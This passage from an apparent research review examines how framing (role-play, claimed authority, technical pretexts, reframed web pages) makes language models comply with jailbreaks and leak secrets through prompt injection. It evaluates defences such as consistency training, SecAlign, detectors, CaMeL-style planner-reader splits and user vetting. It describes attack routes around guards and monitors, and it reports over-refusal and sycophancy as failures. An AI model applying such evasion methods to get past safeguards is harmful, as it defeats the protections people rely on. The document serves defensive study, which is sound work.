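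This trade-off is similar to the problem in the Talos logs. A defender and an attacker may ask for the same test of the same system, and both may say they have permission. A model that readily believes defenders will also help more attackers, unless something other than the wording of the request distinguishes them. However, the low refusal rate may not be due to framing at all.

### Is framing losing its effect?

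Injections succeed less often against newer models, as the figures for Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra in the section on agents indicate. Opus 5.5 partly continues that trend. Anthropic reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test in its system card, but was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

Progress on harmful requests from users is less even. Opus 5.5 gave slightly fewer harmless responses to single messages than Opus 5, and the decline was mainly on illegal substances. In longer conversations, it improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations. These mixed results are hard to reconcile with a general improvement in robustness to framing, unless changes in how readily the model answers plain requests are hiding it.

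These results, like the injection figures, don't separate plain requests from framed ones, so framing could matter as much as before. For example, if the attack success rate fell from 10% to 2% for plain requests and from 30% to 22% for framed ones, the model would be safer, but framing would still add 20 percentage points.

Persuasion had a smaller effect in the 2026 experiments by Meincke and colleagues. This is the best direct evidence of a decline, but it is only suggestive because the models and requests also changed. The Talos logs are some evidence against a decline, since unsupported claims of permission still worked on widely used coding assistants in 2026, but they include no earlier period for comparison.

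Developers could settle much of this by testing successive models on matched plain and framed requests. Testing first with the product's safeguards off would show whether framing matters less in newer models. Repeating the tests with the safeguards on would show how much of the remaining effect reaches users.

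## Defences that train the model or check its input

Testing a defence can also help show what causes the weakness. If one defence stops role-play, claimed authority and sycophancy, the three probably have something in common. However, a model that has only become quicker to refuse would also resist jailbreaks, so researchers need to check that it still answers harmless requests that use the same frames.

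### Training a model to ignore the wrapping

Consistency training teaches a model to respond to a framed request as it would to the plain one. Irpan and colleagues applied it to jailbreaks in four steps:

1. Give the model a clean prompt, which is a harmful request in plain words, and record its answer.
2. Make a wrapped prompt by adding a jailbreak to the same request, such as a role-play or a long list of harmless requests that hides the harmful one.
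3. Keep only the pairs in which the model refuses the clean prompt but answers the wrapped one.
4. Train the model to give its own clean answer when it receives the wrapped prompt.

This produced between 830 and 1,330 training examples, depending on the model. For sycophancy, the clean prompt is a multiple-choice question and the wrapped prompt adds that the user prefers a wrong answer.

The model supplies the target answers, so nobody has to write them and they always reflect the developer's current policy. But the method can only extend good behaviour the model already has. If a model answers a plainly worded harmful request, consistency training would teach it to answer the framed version too, which is why the third step matters.

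A second version of the method trains the model's activations and ignores its answers. It builds on the patching experiment on sycophancy. Training adjusts the model until it produces the clean activations by itself, so nobody has to copy them in. The quantity to minimise is

L = average over *t* and *l* of ‖h(wrapped) − h₀(clean)‖²,

where h is the list of activations at token *t* and layer *l* in the model under training, and h₀ is the matching list from the original model, which stays fixed. If each list had only two numbers, h = (3, 1) and h₀ = (1, 1) would contribute (3 − 1)² + (1 − 1)², or 4, to the average.

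The average covers every layer but only the tokens that both prompts share at the end, because training on all positions was unstable. If a jailbreak adds text after the request, the shared part can shrink to the single token that closes the prompt, leaving little to train on.

Training on answers cut the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model from 2025, from 67.8% to 2.9% on one jailbreak test. The table averages the published results over two jailbreak tests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

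| Training | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 93.8% |
| Consistency of answers | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Consistency of activations | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| Answers from an older model | 12.6% | 85.1% |
| Preference for the clean answer | 5.8% | 73.8% |

Training on answers nearly eliminated the jailbreaks, but the model also refused many more harmless requests. The share of harmless requests it answered fell most for those written in the style of a jailbreak, from 98.1% to 73.1%. The model seems to have learned partly to treat the framing itself as a reason to refuse, since a model that ignored the framing would have answered these requests as often as before. Claude v1.3 apparently did the same with role-play in 2023.

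The training data encouraged over-refusal because it paired every jailbreak with a refusal. Irpan and colleagues did not try to limit over-refusal in these experiments, and they expect that adding harmless examples would reduce it. They chose each model by a score that combined safety and helpfulness. Some other settings led to less over-refusal but smaller safety gains.

In the row for the older model, the target refusals came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the training did not make the model consistent with itself. This training still removed most of the jailbreaks, and it left the model answering more harmless requests than consistency training did. Much of the benefit therefore probably comes from showing the model examples of jailbreaks paired with refusals. Mismatched generalisation predicts this result, which doesn't require the model to have learned to separate goal from framing in general.

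The study by Irpan and colleagues is a limited test of a shared weakness. Their jailbreak tests combined attack methods from the training set with new ones, and they did not report the results separately, so the tests can't show how far protection extends to an unseen attack family. They also trained separate models for sycophancy and jailbreaks, so success at both does not show that fixing one fixes the other.

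The activation version did about as well as the answer version on sycophancy. With either one, for example, Gemma 3 27B avoided the user's wrong answer on about 80% of questions, up from 67.8%. On jailbreaks, the activation version's results varied widely by model. On one test, it cut the attack success rate from 71.3% to 13.5% for Gemma 2 27B, but only from 88.8% to 72.4% for Gemma 3 4B. This could mean that jailbreaks work differently from sycophancy in some models, or only that fewer tokens were available for training.

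### Whether fixing one failure fixes another

In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether training against one failure affects others, by training copies of Gemma 3 27B against one failure each and then measuring the rest. The failures included sycophancy, jailbreaks and frustration, in which some models produce increasingly distressed text after a user repeatedly rejects their answers.

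| Trained against | Sycophancy (untrained = 1) | Jailbreak success | Frustration (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.00 | 49% | 4.50 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 47% | 5.91 |
| Jailbreaks | 0.42 | 51% | 0.81 |
| Frustration | 0.94 | 87% | 0.54 |

Training against jailbreaks more than halved sycophancy, although the training data contained no examples of sycophancy. Gautam and colleagues suggest that in both jailbreaks and sycophancy, a confident but misleading context pushes the model towards the wrong instruction, and that training can teach a more stable response.

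The same row contains evidence against this explanation. Jailbreak training did not reduce jailbreaks on this model, so it did not change what made them work. Training against sycophancy almost eliminated sycophancy but left jailbreaks nearly unchanged. If one weakness caused both failures, removing it should have reduced both. The comparison also lacks a copy of the model trained for as long on unrelated text, which would show whether further training of any kind reduces sycophancy.

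Frustration training made jailbreaks much more successful. Gautam and colleagues think the model learned to stay calm and keep engaging under pressure, which is the wrong response to a harmful request. The effect of consistency training therefore depends on which behaviour it makes consistent, and improving one behaviour doesn't improve them all.

Defences can transfer much better within a family of attacks. In another experiment, the attacker gives the model a series of innocuous biographical facts about a notorious person until the model begins to answer as that person. Gautam and colleagues trained Gemma 3 27B only on facts about Hitler and tested it on 44 personas, 43 of them new. One method, training on answers, stopped the model from adopting any of the personas. But none of their methods stopped the attack when the facts came after the question, and none worked on a different, widely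 used sycophancy test.

In a smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, three methods that train internal activity changed activations in similar ways, while training on answers changed them in an unrelated direction. All of these methods can reduce sycophancy, so a failure can have more than one remedy. This means that a remedy working on two failures is weaker evidence that they share a cause.

### Training on the model's own mistakes

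In the version of consistency training that Irpan and colleagues used, the target answers are fixed before training begins. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that models then tend to memorise the wording of the examples. In their method, the model writes a new answer to the wrapped prompt at each step, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees only the clean prompt, scores every token of that answer. The penalty for a token is

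log *p*(token | wrapped prompt) − log *q*(token | clean prompt),

where *p* is the probability from the model under training and *q* is the probability from the frozen copy. If the model gives a token a 50% chance and the copy gives it 5%, the penalty is log 10, or about 2.3. The model learns to avoid text that it would not have written without the framing.

They tested both methods on two Qwen3 models and gpt-oss-20b, using 100 harmful requests for training and 100 others for testing. On a fixed set of jailbreaks, attack success rates fell from 32–38% to at most 1% with the new method and at most 4% with the older one, so this test showed little difference between them. They then used reinforcement learning to train a separate attacker model against each defended model. The attacker succeeded on 97% of the requests when there was no defence, but almost never against the new method.

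The paper gives conflicting figures for the older method. The abstract reports that it stopped 87% of these attacks on average, but the results section gives an attack success rate of 5%, which would mean it stopped 95%. The separate results for the three models support the 5% figure.

Jailbreak training with the older method also reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on tests of science, mathematics and instruction-following. A low attack success rate after that training is therefore poor evidence that the model had learned to recognise harmful requests despite their framing. The new method preserved much more of the model's ability.

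These results are encouraging because the attacker could adjust to each defence. But the attacker was a small model with a fixed training budget. The defended models had also trained on jailbreaks from an automated rewriting method that often produces role-play. Han and colleagues do not report results by attack family, so it is unclear whether the protection extends to attacks that use claimed authority or ciphers.

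### When the frame should matter

Consistency training assumes that the wrapping is irrelevant, which is not always true. In one example from Han and colleagues, the plain request is for a phishing script, and the wrapped one is for a film scene in which a scammer tries to get a victim's banking details. The model trained with the older method wrote the scene. The model trained with the new method refused, which Han and colleagues present as the correct result.

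A screenwriter could honestly ask for that scene, and a short one need not contain anything a criminal could use. Requiring the same answer to both prompts prevents the model from writing a harmless version.

*Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent, states the requirement as f(g(x)) = f(x), where x is a prompt, g adds something to it and f is the model's response. This is desirable only if g adds nothing relevant. A model should keep its answer when a prompt falsely claims that an expert favours option B, but it should change its answer when the user offers a correction they can support. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports that the training makes models follow cues less without teaching them which cues deserve attention. *Position* also cites evidence that consistency training can amplify sycophancy in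 models that researchers have deliberately given a flaw.

### Teaching a model whose instructions count

In instruction-hierarchy training, developers give the model conflicting instructions from different sources and reward it for following the higher-ranked source. *IH-Challenge* (2026) is a dataset designed to improve how well frontier models do this. The high scores of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on HiddenLayer's benchmark suggest that models can learn to follow the hierarchy quite well.

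This training should help most when a frame misrepresents its source, such as a user's message that claims to come from an administrator. It should help less with fiction or urgency in a genuine user's request, because the user has the right to give instructions and the model still has to judge the content. If the training worked against one kind of frame but not the other, that would suggest that claimed authority exploits a separate fault. A study could test this by measuring how often each kind of frame succeeds on the same model before and after the training.

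SecAlign, a defence published in 2025, applies a similar idea to indirect prompt injection. It fine-tunes Llama 3.1 8B to ignore instructions in a channel reserved for untrusted text. Rahman and Kim tested it on an agent that holds a secret, placing the web page in the untrusted channel. When a standard injection told the model to disregard its instructions and print a phrase, the undefended model complied in all 20 trials and the SecAlign model in none, so the defence was working as intended.

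On the reframed pages, however, the model trained with SecAlign leaked the secret in 32.5% of trials, compared with 21.2% for the undefended model. Putting the page in a separate channel without SecAlign's training resulted in leaks in 38.8% of trials. Each figure comes from a single run, so the ranking is uncertain, but neither defence came close to preventing the leaks.

The result suggests that SecAlign learned to recognise text that looks like an injected command. A reframed page looks like part of the task, so the training doesn't apply. SecAlign was trained to follow instructions in text, though, and an agent that calls tools is a different setting.

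A developer can also change the instructions without changing the model. As described earlier, a broad ban on sending the secret "in any form" stopped GPT-4o's leaks, but with a narrower ban that listed specific behaviours, it still leaked in 48.8% of trials.

It is unclear whether the broad clause would cover new attacks. Rahman and Kim tried three more framings, but these failed even under the original policy, so the results could not show whether the clause helps. A broad ban would also block legitimate uses, since many real agents hold a password so that they can send it to the right service.

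### Asking the model to reason first

A model that reasons before it answers may detect that a frame is irrelevant, but reasoning alone is not enough. Han and colleagues found that, without a defence, Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on was about as vulnerable to their fixed jailbreaks (38%) as Qwen3-4B without reasoning (32%). The trained attacker averaged 97% success across three undefended models, so it must have succeeded at least 91% of the time on each.

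*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) argues that defences should check whether an action serves the user's task, whereas existing ones examine each piece of incoming text for signs of an attack. In principle, checking the action is less sensitive to framing. If a user asks for a summary of a web page and the page describes a secret as a checksum, sending the secret still does not help summarise the page. However, the model also reads the attacker's account of what the task requires, which may persuade it that the action is necessary.

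### Rewriting the input in plain English

A developer can leave the model unchanged and rewrite the request before the model judges it. Broomfield and colleagues designed a guardrail that does this in three stages. A model first rewrites the prompt, including any images, as a plain English instruction that states the core intent. The main model then responds to the rewritten version. If that response is a refusal, the user receives it. Otherwise, the system discards it, and the main model answers the original prompt.

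This rewriting guardrail cut the success rate of image-based attacks on GPT-4o from 44% to 6%, but raised the share of harmless requests refused from 13% to 17%. NeMo Guardrails, a widely used package from Nvidia, cut attack success to 7% but refused 42% of harmless requests. The harmless test had only 90 requests, each in two image formats, so the rewriting guardrail's small increase in refusals could be due to chance.

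The guardrail takes much more computation than an unprotected system, which generates only one answer. For a harmless request, the guarded system has to rewrite the request, generate a trial answer, check it for refusal and then generate a final answer. Broomfield and colleagues recommend a rewriting model at least as capable as the main one, because a weaker model might fail to understand a request that the main model can follow.

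The test did not include role-play or claimed authority, so it is unclear how well rewriting would work against framing. A story is already in plain English, and the rewriting model has to determine whether the story's core intent is the crime or the fiction. The frame could mislead that model too, and the prompt would then reach the main model with its framing intact.

Honest users face the opposite risk, because the rewriting model may remove a nurse's profession or a novelist's plot as inessential. The main model would then receive only a bare request about overdoses or poisons, and might refuse it. A test of this guardrail on framing would therefore need to include honest requests that depend on their context.

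### Detecting unusual framing

Farzam and colleagues use their framing representation to detect jailbreaks without changing the model. The detector learns how the representations of about 1,200 harmless prompts usually vary. It then measures how much of a new prompt's representation lies outside that variation, and flags the prompt if the amount exceeds the 95th percentile for harmless prompts.

One version of the detector uses activations from the model's last layer, and the other uses activations from whichever layer best separates harmless from harmful examples in a small set. The best-layer version classified 74% to 94% of prompts correctly on eight open models, compared with 59% to 75% for JBShield, an earlier detector that also uses activations. Both versions add little computation because the model processes the prompt anyway.

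A framing detector should work equally well whatever the attacker's goal. Farzam and colleagues tested this by holding back some categories of goal, such as fraud, from training. They describe the results as strong, but in the best-layer version average accuracy fell from about 81% to 74%. Accuracy fell on five of the eight models, from 94% to 65% in the worst case, and rose on the other three. One explanation is that the framing representation also contains information about the goal, which the detector had learned to use. The harmless prompts in their dataset include film scripts and novels, so a fictional setting alone could not have separated the two groups.

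The threshold implies that the detector flags about 5% of harmless prompts, even when they resemble its reference set. When attacks are rare, these false alarms would outnumber the attacks it catches. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of every 100,000 requests are framed jailbreaks and the detector catches 80 of them. It would also flag about 5,000 harmless requests, so more than 98% of flagged requests would be harmless. Users with unusual but legitimate contexts, such as crime novelists and security testers, would probably be flagged more often than other honest users.

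A developer could make this error rate more tolerable by sending flagged prompts for a closer check instead of refusing them. The detector would then only need to identify unusual frames, not determine whether they are dishonest.

### Using a separate model as a judge

An agent that falls for an injection may be able to recognise it when asked directly. Rahman and Kim asked GPT-4o mini only to decide whether a page told the reader to disclose, sign, encode or send a secret. It flagged all 80 copies of the reframed pages and no clean ones. As an agent, the same model had leaked the secret on 62.5% of trials with those pages. The model could spot the attack from the page, but the task of summarising the page did not lead it to do so.

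This result resembles the evidence from model activations that persuasion can stop a refusal while the model still detects the harm. In both cases, framing seems to affect what the model does more than what it can detect. The parallel is suggestive, but the agent experiment did not measure activations.

Rahman and Kim wrote the judge's instructions with these attacks in mind and call the result an upper bound. A general-purpose judge might miss the attacks. The clean pages were also an easy test for false alarms. Honest technical documentation often tells readers to sign a message or send a key, which a judge could mistake for an attack.

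General classifiers do less well on framed requests. Farzam and colleagues report that Llama Guard, which reads only the text, correctly classified 53% to 76% of known framed jailbreaks, depending on which of five models the attack targeted.

Stronger filters also tend to help more against some attack families than others. In the simulated email assistant that Wang tested, 68% of persona attacks got past a keyword filter but only 12% got past the strongest filter, while for emotional appeals the figures were 56% and 44%. These numbers also need caution because disguised text passed the strongest filter slightly more often than the next strongest (76% and 72%), although the strongest is supposed to apply all of the weaker filter's checks and more.

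### The cost to honest users

Over-refusal figures are hard to interpret because researchers measure them on harmless requests chosen to look dangerous. The share of these requests that Gemini 2.5 Flash answered fell by 18 percentage points after training on answers. If such requests made up 1% of ordinary use, the training would cause about two extra refusals in every 1,000 requests. The average user would hardly notice, but someone who works in security or writes crime fiction might run into these refusals every day.

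More training data can prevent some refusals of harmless requests. A developer can put harmless requests in jailbreak-style wrapping and reward the model for answering them, so that the wrapping no longer predicts a refusal. This should work for role-play, where the harmful and harmless versions ask for different things.

Training a model to respond consistently cannot work as well when users claim to have permission, because a security tester and a criminal may send exactly the same words. Even a perfectly consistent model could not tell them apart.

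### Attackers who adapt

Most of the results above come from fixed attacks, but a real attacker can study a defence and adapt to it. Defences usually do much worse in tests that allow this. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites one team that got past 12 published defences more than 90% of the time, and another that got past eight injection defences more than 50% of the time. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) reports that the attacks on the 12 defences used automated search, reinforcement learning and human-guided exploration. It adds that researchers have also evaded detectors that read activations, so the framing detector may be vulnerable too.

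The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is smaller in some newer tests. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* compared the strongest fixed attack on each defence with the strongest adaptive one. On Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7% for the fixed attacks and 41.8% for the adaptive ones. On Llama 3.1 8B, it was 11.5 points higher for the adaptive attacks. The paper attributes part of the problem to adversarial training on too narrow a range of attack strategies.

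These failures show that most defences learned to recognise particular attacks, but they don't establish framing as the cause, because adaptive attackers also use gibberish strings and other methods. An adaptive test that kept the request fixed and varied only its plain-language framing would give better evidence about the weakness to framing.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine arrangements of defences against an attacker that evolved its strategy over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. With only their default safety settings, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all revealed every secret they held, although Claude took longer. The only defence that did not fail was a check on the output, written in ordinary application code, which leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks.

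That check was simpler than a jailbreak filter because the developer knows what the secret is, so a program can look for it whatever story the attacker told. A harmful answer has no fixed text to search for, so screening for one requires a classifier that can judge meaning. If the answer is written as a story or a training exercise, the framing may influence the classifier too.

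## Defences that limit what a misled model can do

Most of the defences in the previous section rely on a model or filter to judge text that an attacker can reword. A developer can instead assume that attackers will sometimes mislead the model, and restrict what it can do when they succeed. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) state the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

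An ordinary program can often limit what a misled model does without reading the attacker's wording. For example, if the program checks only the address an agent is sending data to, a story about audits or checksums can't change the result of that check.

### Lists of permitted destinations

The simplest design is a list of addresses the agent may send data to. A program checks every outgoing call against the list and blocks any call to an address that isn't on it, whatever the message contains. If the program requires an exact match, it also blocks addresses that imitate a trusted one, like those on two of the reframed pages described earlier.

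A list of approved destinations works only if the developer can name every legitimate one in advance. An agent that answers customers' emails has to write to strangers, and the list would block those messages. The list also has to be specific. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a system permits email in general, an injected instruction can still cause sensitive data to be sent out in a plausible message.

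### Separating the planner from the reader

A more flexible design divides the agent between two models. The planner sees the user's request and decides what to do, but never sees outside text. The reader processes outside text but has no tools. CaMeL, published in 2025, is the best-known system built on this idea. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the approach with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to a boss, John Doe:

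1. The planner writes a short program from the request alone. The program reads the calendar, has the reader format the entries and emails the result to John Doe.
2. Ordinary software runs the program and passes the calendar entries to the reader.
3. The software stores the reader's text under a variable name, so that the program can use the text without the planner seeing it.
4. The software sends the stored text to the address the planner chose.

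An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can mislead the model that reads it, but it cannot add a recipient to the email, because the planner wrote the program before anything opened the calendar. The instruction can still change the body of the email, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

### Tracking where a value came from

The split leaves a gap when the plan takes an important value from outside text. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that contains an attacker's account number. An agent that reads the invoice and pays it follows the plan correctly but sends the money to the attacker, who did not need to write any instructions.

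To close this gap, CaMeL labels each value with where it came from and who may receive it. Before any tool runs, software checks these labels against the rules for that tool. A rule might require the account number in a payment to come from a trusted source. SPA keeps such labels on stored data too, so an invoice the agent saved on Monday is still untrusted when the user asks to pay it on Tuesday.

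*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which also labels everything the planner has read. Once an untrusted email enters the planner's context, FIDES can block consequential actions such as writing to an external address. To keep the agent useful, it can hide untrusted text in a variable, or have a separate model extract an answer from the text in a fixed format.

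Tracking has to cover decisions as well as data. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) describes a plan that takes one of two actions depending on the reader's answer. If an injection makes that answer depend on a private note, the choice of action reveals what the note contains, even if the system never sends the note itself.

### A trial on reframed pages

In August 2026, Rahman and Kim tested a destination list and a planner-reader split on the reframed pages that had got past SecAlign. Their split also kept the secret from the reader. Both defences reduced the leak rate from 21.2% to 0% with Llama 3.1 8B.

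These zeros follow largely from the design, as Rahman and Kim acknowledge. They counted a leak when the agent sent the secret to an untrusted address, which is what the list blocks. In the split, the reader does not have the secret, so it cannot reveal it. The planner could still leak it by mistake, and Rahman and Kim mention one such slip in 100 trials, although their results table lists none.

The split preserved 90% of task utility, meaning that the summary named the page's main subjects in 9 of 10 clean runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be between 60% and 98%. The task was also easy for this design, because the agent took a single step and its plan did not depend on the page's contents.

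A guard that has to recognise the secret in the output did much worse. Like the output check at the end of the previous section, it can fail if the attacker gets the agent to disguise the secret. When Rahman and Kim tried this on GPT-4o, a guard that looked for the exact secret reduced leaks only from 56.7% to 50.0%. An improved guard that could undo those disguises stopped all the leaks that used them. It made no difference against disguises it was not built for, and the agent leaked the secret in 33.3% of trials.

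The destination list avoids this problem because it works without detecting the secret. For agents that must be able to write to anyone, Rahman and Kim recommend tracking the secret from its source, but they did not test this.

### What the protection costs

A fixed plan works poorly for tasks in which the agent needs information before it can choose its actions. Costa and colleagues call a task data-dependent if the tool calls or final answer needed to complete it depend on what the agent finds. One example is a request to do everything due today on a to-do list, because the planner cannot choose the right tools before reading the list.

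AgentDojo, the standard test of these defences, simulates work with email, banking, travel and office chat. Only 6 of its 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way, according to *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026), which adds 60 new tasks that all require it, for example because a website requires the agent to log in first. *CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo with 15 open-weight models, most of them small. *Beyond Instruction Override* (Zhang, Bertran and colleagues, 2026) tested five larger models on 90 cases in which the attacker tries to corrupt the user's task without replacing it. The table gives their results for CaMeL, with completion rates measured without an attack.

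| Test | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, CaMeL | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues, average of 15 models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Zhang and colleagues, average of 5 models | 17.0% | 1.3% | 95.3% | 13.3% |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 0% | 53.3% | 0% |

CaMeL almost eliminated successful attacks in all three tests. On AgentDyn, however, it completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. An agent that does nothing also avoids attacks, so the 0% attack success rate there is not evidence of useful protection. Li and colleagues chose tasks that a fixed plan handles badly, and how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness in practice depends on how common such tasks are.

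The number of tasks completed per successful attack is a fairer measure of protection. In the runs under attack, the agents tested by Xu and colleagues completed about 190 tasks per successful attack with CaMeL and three without it. The agents tested by Zhang and colleagues completed about 11 with CaMeL and five without it. Much of the apparent protection in Zhang and colleagues' test therefore came from the agents doing less.

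Some of the lost work is due more to weak planners than to the design. For 8 of the 15 models that Xu and colleagues tested, more than 15% of the planner's programs failed to run. CaMeL also used over three times as many tokens as the undefended agent, partly because of repeated attempts to repair these programs.

Tracking values also reduces the number of tasks an agent completes, an effect Girrens and Wang measured separately. With a fixed plan but no tracking, their agent, based on GPT-5.4 nano, completed 53.0% of AgentDojo tasks, and 4 of 949 attacks succeeded. With tracking, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29.0% of the tasks. The software rejected about half of all runs, typically because the plan used outside data in a protected action. A genuine invoice also comes from outside, so a strict rule blocks it along with a forged one. AgentDojo probably understates the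 benefit of tracking, because its attacks mostly plant instructions and seldom supply a false value for an action the user wanted.

When Girrens and Wang split the same tasks over several requests, tracking lowered the task completion rate from 62.5% to 35.3%. The attack success rate was already only 0.3% without tracking and fell to 0.2% with it. They note that the attack was a weak test of instructions that are stored in memory and take effect later.

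Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, since they normally look at the screen before every action. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long program in advance, with a branch for each situation that might arise. These programs averaged 41 tool calls, compared with 5 for AgentDojo tasks. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 operating the screen, the system completed 28% of the tasks that the unprotected agent could do. The figure rose to 57% with five attempts per task, but this assumes that someone can tell which attempt succeeded.

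CaMeL may also fail to protect agents when developers adapt it to a new setting. *INFUSE* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style control for command-line agents left the attack success rate about the same. The researchers limit this finding to their own adaptation.

Newer designs try to complete some of the tasks that earlier defences prevented. *APPA* (2026) describes a system that looks for a permitted way to continue when a rule blocks an action, whereas earlier systems stop. The system completed 64.2% to 91% of tasks, with no successful attacks in 1,320 protected runs. This result is promising, but it holds only for the policies tested, and the CaMeL figures come from different tasks.

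### Who writes the rules

A check that ignores the attacker's wording can still fail if a model writes the check's rules. Progent, another defence for agents, has the agent's own model write a policy on which tool calls to allow and update it as results come in. Xu and colleagues found that attacks on agents using Progent still succeeded with 14 of the 15 models, though there were 676 successes in total, compared with 2,322 for undefended agents. In two model families, the larger models were easier to attack, with or without Progent.

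Their own system, CapLite, takes the rules from the tools' technical descriptions. Ordinary code allows an action that changes something only if the user's request states the recipient, amount or other value that determines whom or what the action affects. None of 13,935 attacks succeeded, but the agents completed 29.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 50.2% without a defence. If a user describes a recipient without naming them, CapLite has to ask for confirmation, which counted as a failure in the test.

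Zhang and colleagues show why rules about which tools an agent may use are not enough on their own. In one of their cases, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute using the platform's record, which authorises a refund of $899.99. The buyer's evidence gives $1,074.99 as the correct figure. The agent needs the refund tool in either case, so permitting the tool does not stop it from refunding the wrong amount. Progent reduced attack success in this test only from 17.0% to 15.4%.

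The same experiment directly tests whether wording still matters. For each case, the researchers wrote attacks that sought the same harmful outcome but justified it in up to six ways, such as a direct instruction, an invented policy or a false statement of fact. A defence that detects and removes suspicious text reduced the success of direct instructions to 2.4%, but false statements of fact still succeeded 12.1% of the time. With CaMeL, all six types succeeded between 1.0% and 1.5% of the time. The principle predicts this, although an agent that completes few tasks would also produce uniformly low rates.

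### The model can still be wrong

These designs limit the effects of the weakness but don't remove it. When Costa and colleagues switched off the policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES, was vulnerable to practical attacks. A developer who adds a tool or a permitted address may therefore expose the weakness again.

A misled reader can also do damage within a fixed plan. Foerster and colleagues placed advertisements that looked like ordinary cookie notices on web pages. The planner had allowed for cookie notices, so the agent stayed within the plan when it clicked on the advertisement and went to a site the attacker had chosen. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's code and asking another model for a second opinion, but attacks got past both.

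A destination list blocks a leak in the same way whether the model fell for claimed authority or a technical pretext, or simply misread the text. This is an advantage for developers, who don't need to know why the model failed for the defence to work. For the same reason, the success of these defences is not evidence for or against a single underlying weakness.

### Chatbots and vetted users

These methods are hard to apply to jailbreaks. CaMeL, FIDES and SPA all treat the user's request as trusted and everything else as untrusted, but in a jailbreak the user is the attacker. The harmful output is usually the answer itself, which goes only to the person who asked for it. A planner that never reads outside text gives no protection when the misleading story is in the request.

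The nearest equivalent is to check the user's claims outside the conversation. The developer verifies a user's identity and gives the account access to a more permissive model, so the decision no longer depends on a typed claim of permission. In the invented figures from the section on theories, the chance of harm from a user who claimed a profession was 3.3% once every harmful user made the claim. If an identity check stopped 95 of every 100 harmful users and passed all the honest ones, that chance would fall to about 0.17%.

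The leading developers have started to do this for cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a scheme in February, because defenders and attackers can send the same request. In April, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), the company planned to extend access to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams. In an example OpenAI published, one model offers only defensive help with a known flaw, while the more permissive GPT-5.5-Cyber builds a working attack and tries it on a test system.

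Individual applicants for OpenAI's trusted cyber access must pass a government ID check, as Biometric Update reports in *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. They also need a physical security key, which makes it harder for someone else to take over a vetted account. OpenAI gave existing members until 1 October 2026 to comply. Users may work only on systems that they own or have explicit permission to test.

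Anthropic runs a similar Cyber Verification Program. It used to have one level of access, but starting with Claude Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, it has three. Applicants tell Anthropic who they are, describe their security work and provide a statement about their security controls. Independent researchers can apply only for the level called Defense Access.

There is much less evidence about how well vetting works than about the defences for agents. OpenAI's February announcement gives no figures on misuse or on honest users turned away. Its application page, *Request Daybreak Access*, states that the identity and work details OpenAI collects "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse". An identity check shows who the user is, but not whether they have permission to attack a particular server, which was the claim at issue in many of the Talos logs. It also does not prevent indirect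 injection, because a vetted user's agent can still read a malicious web page.
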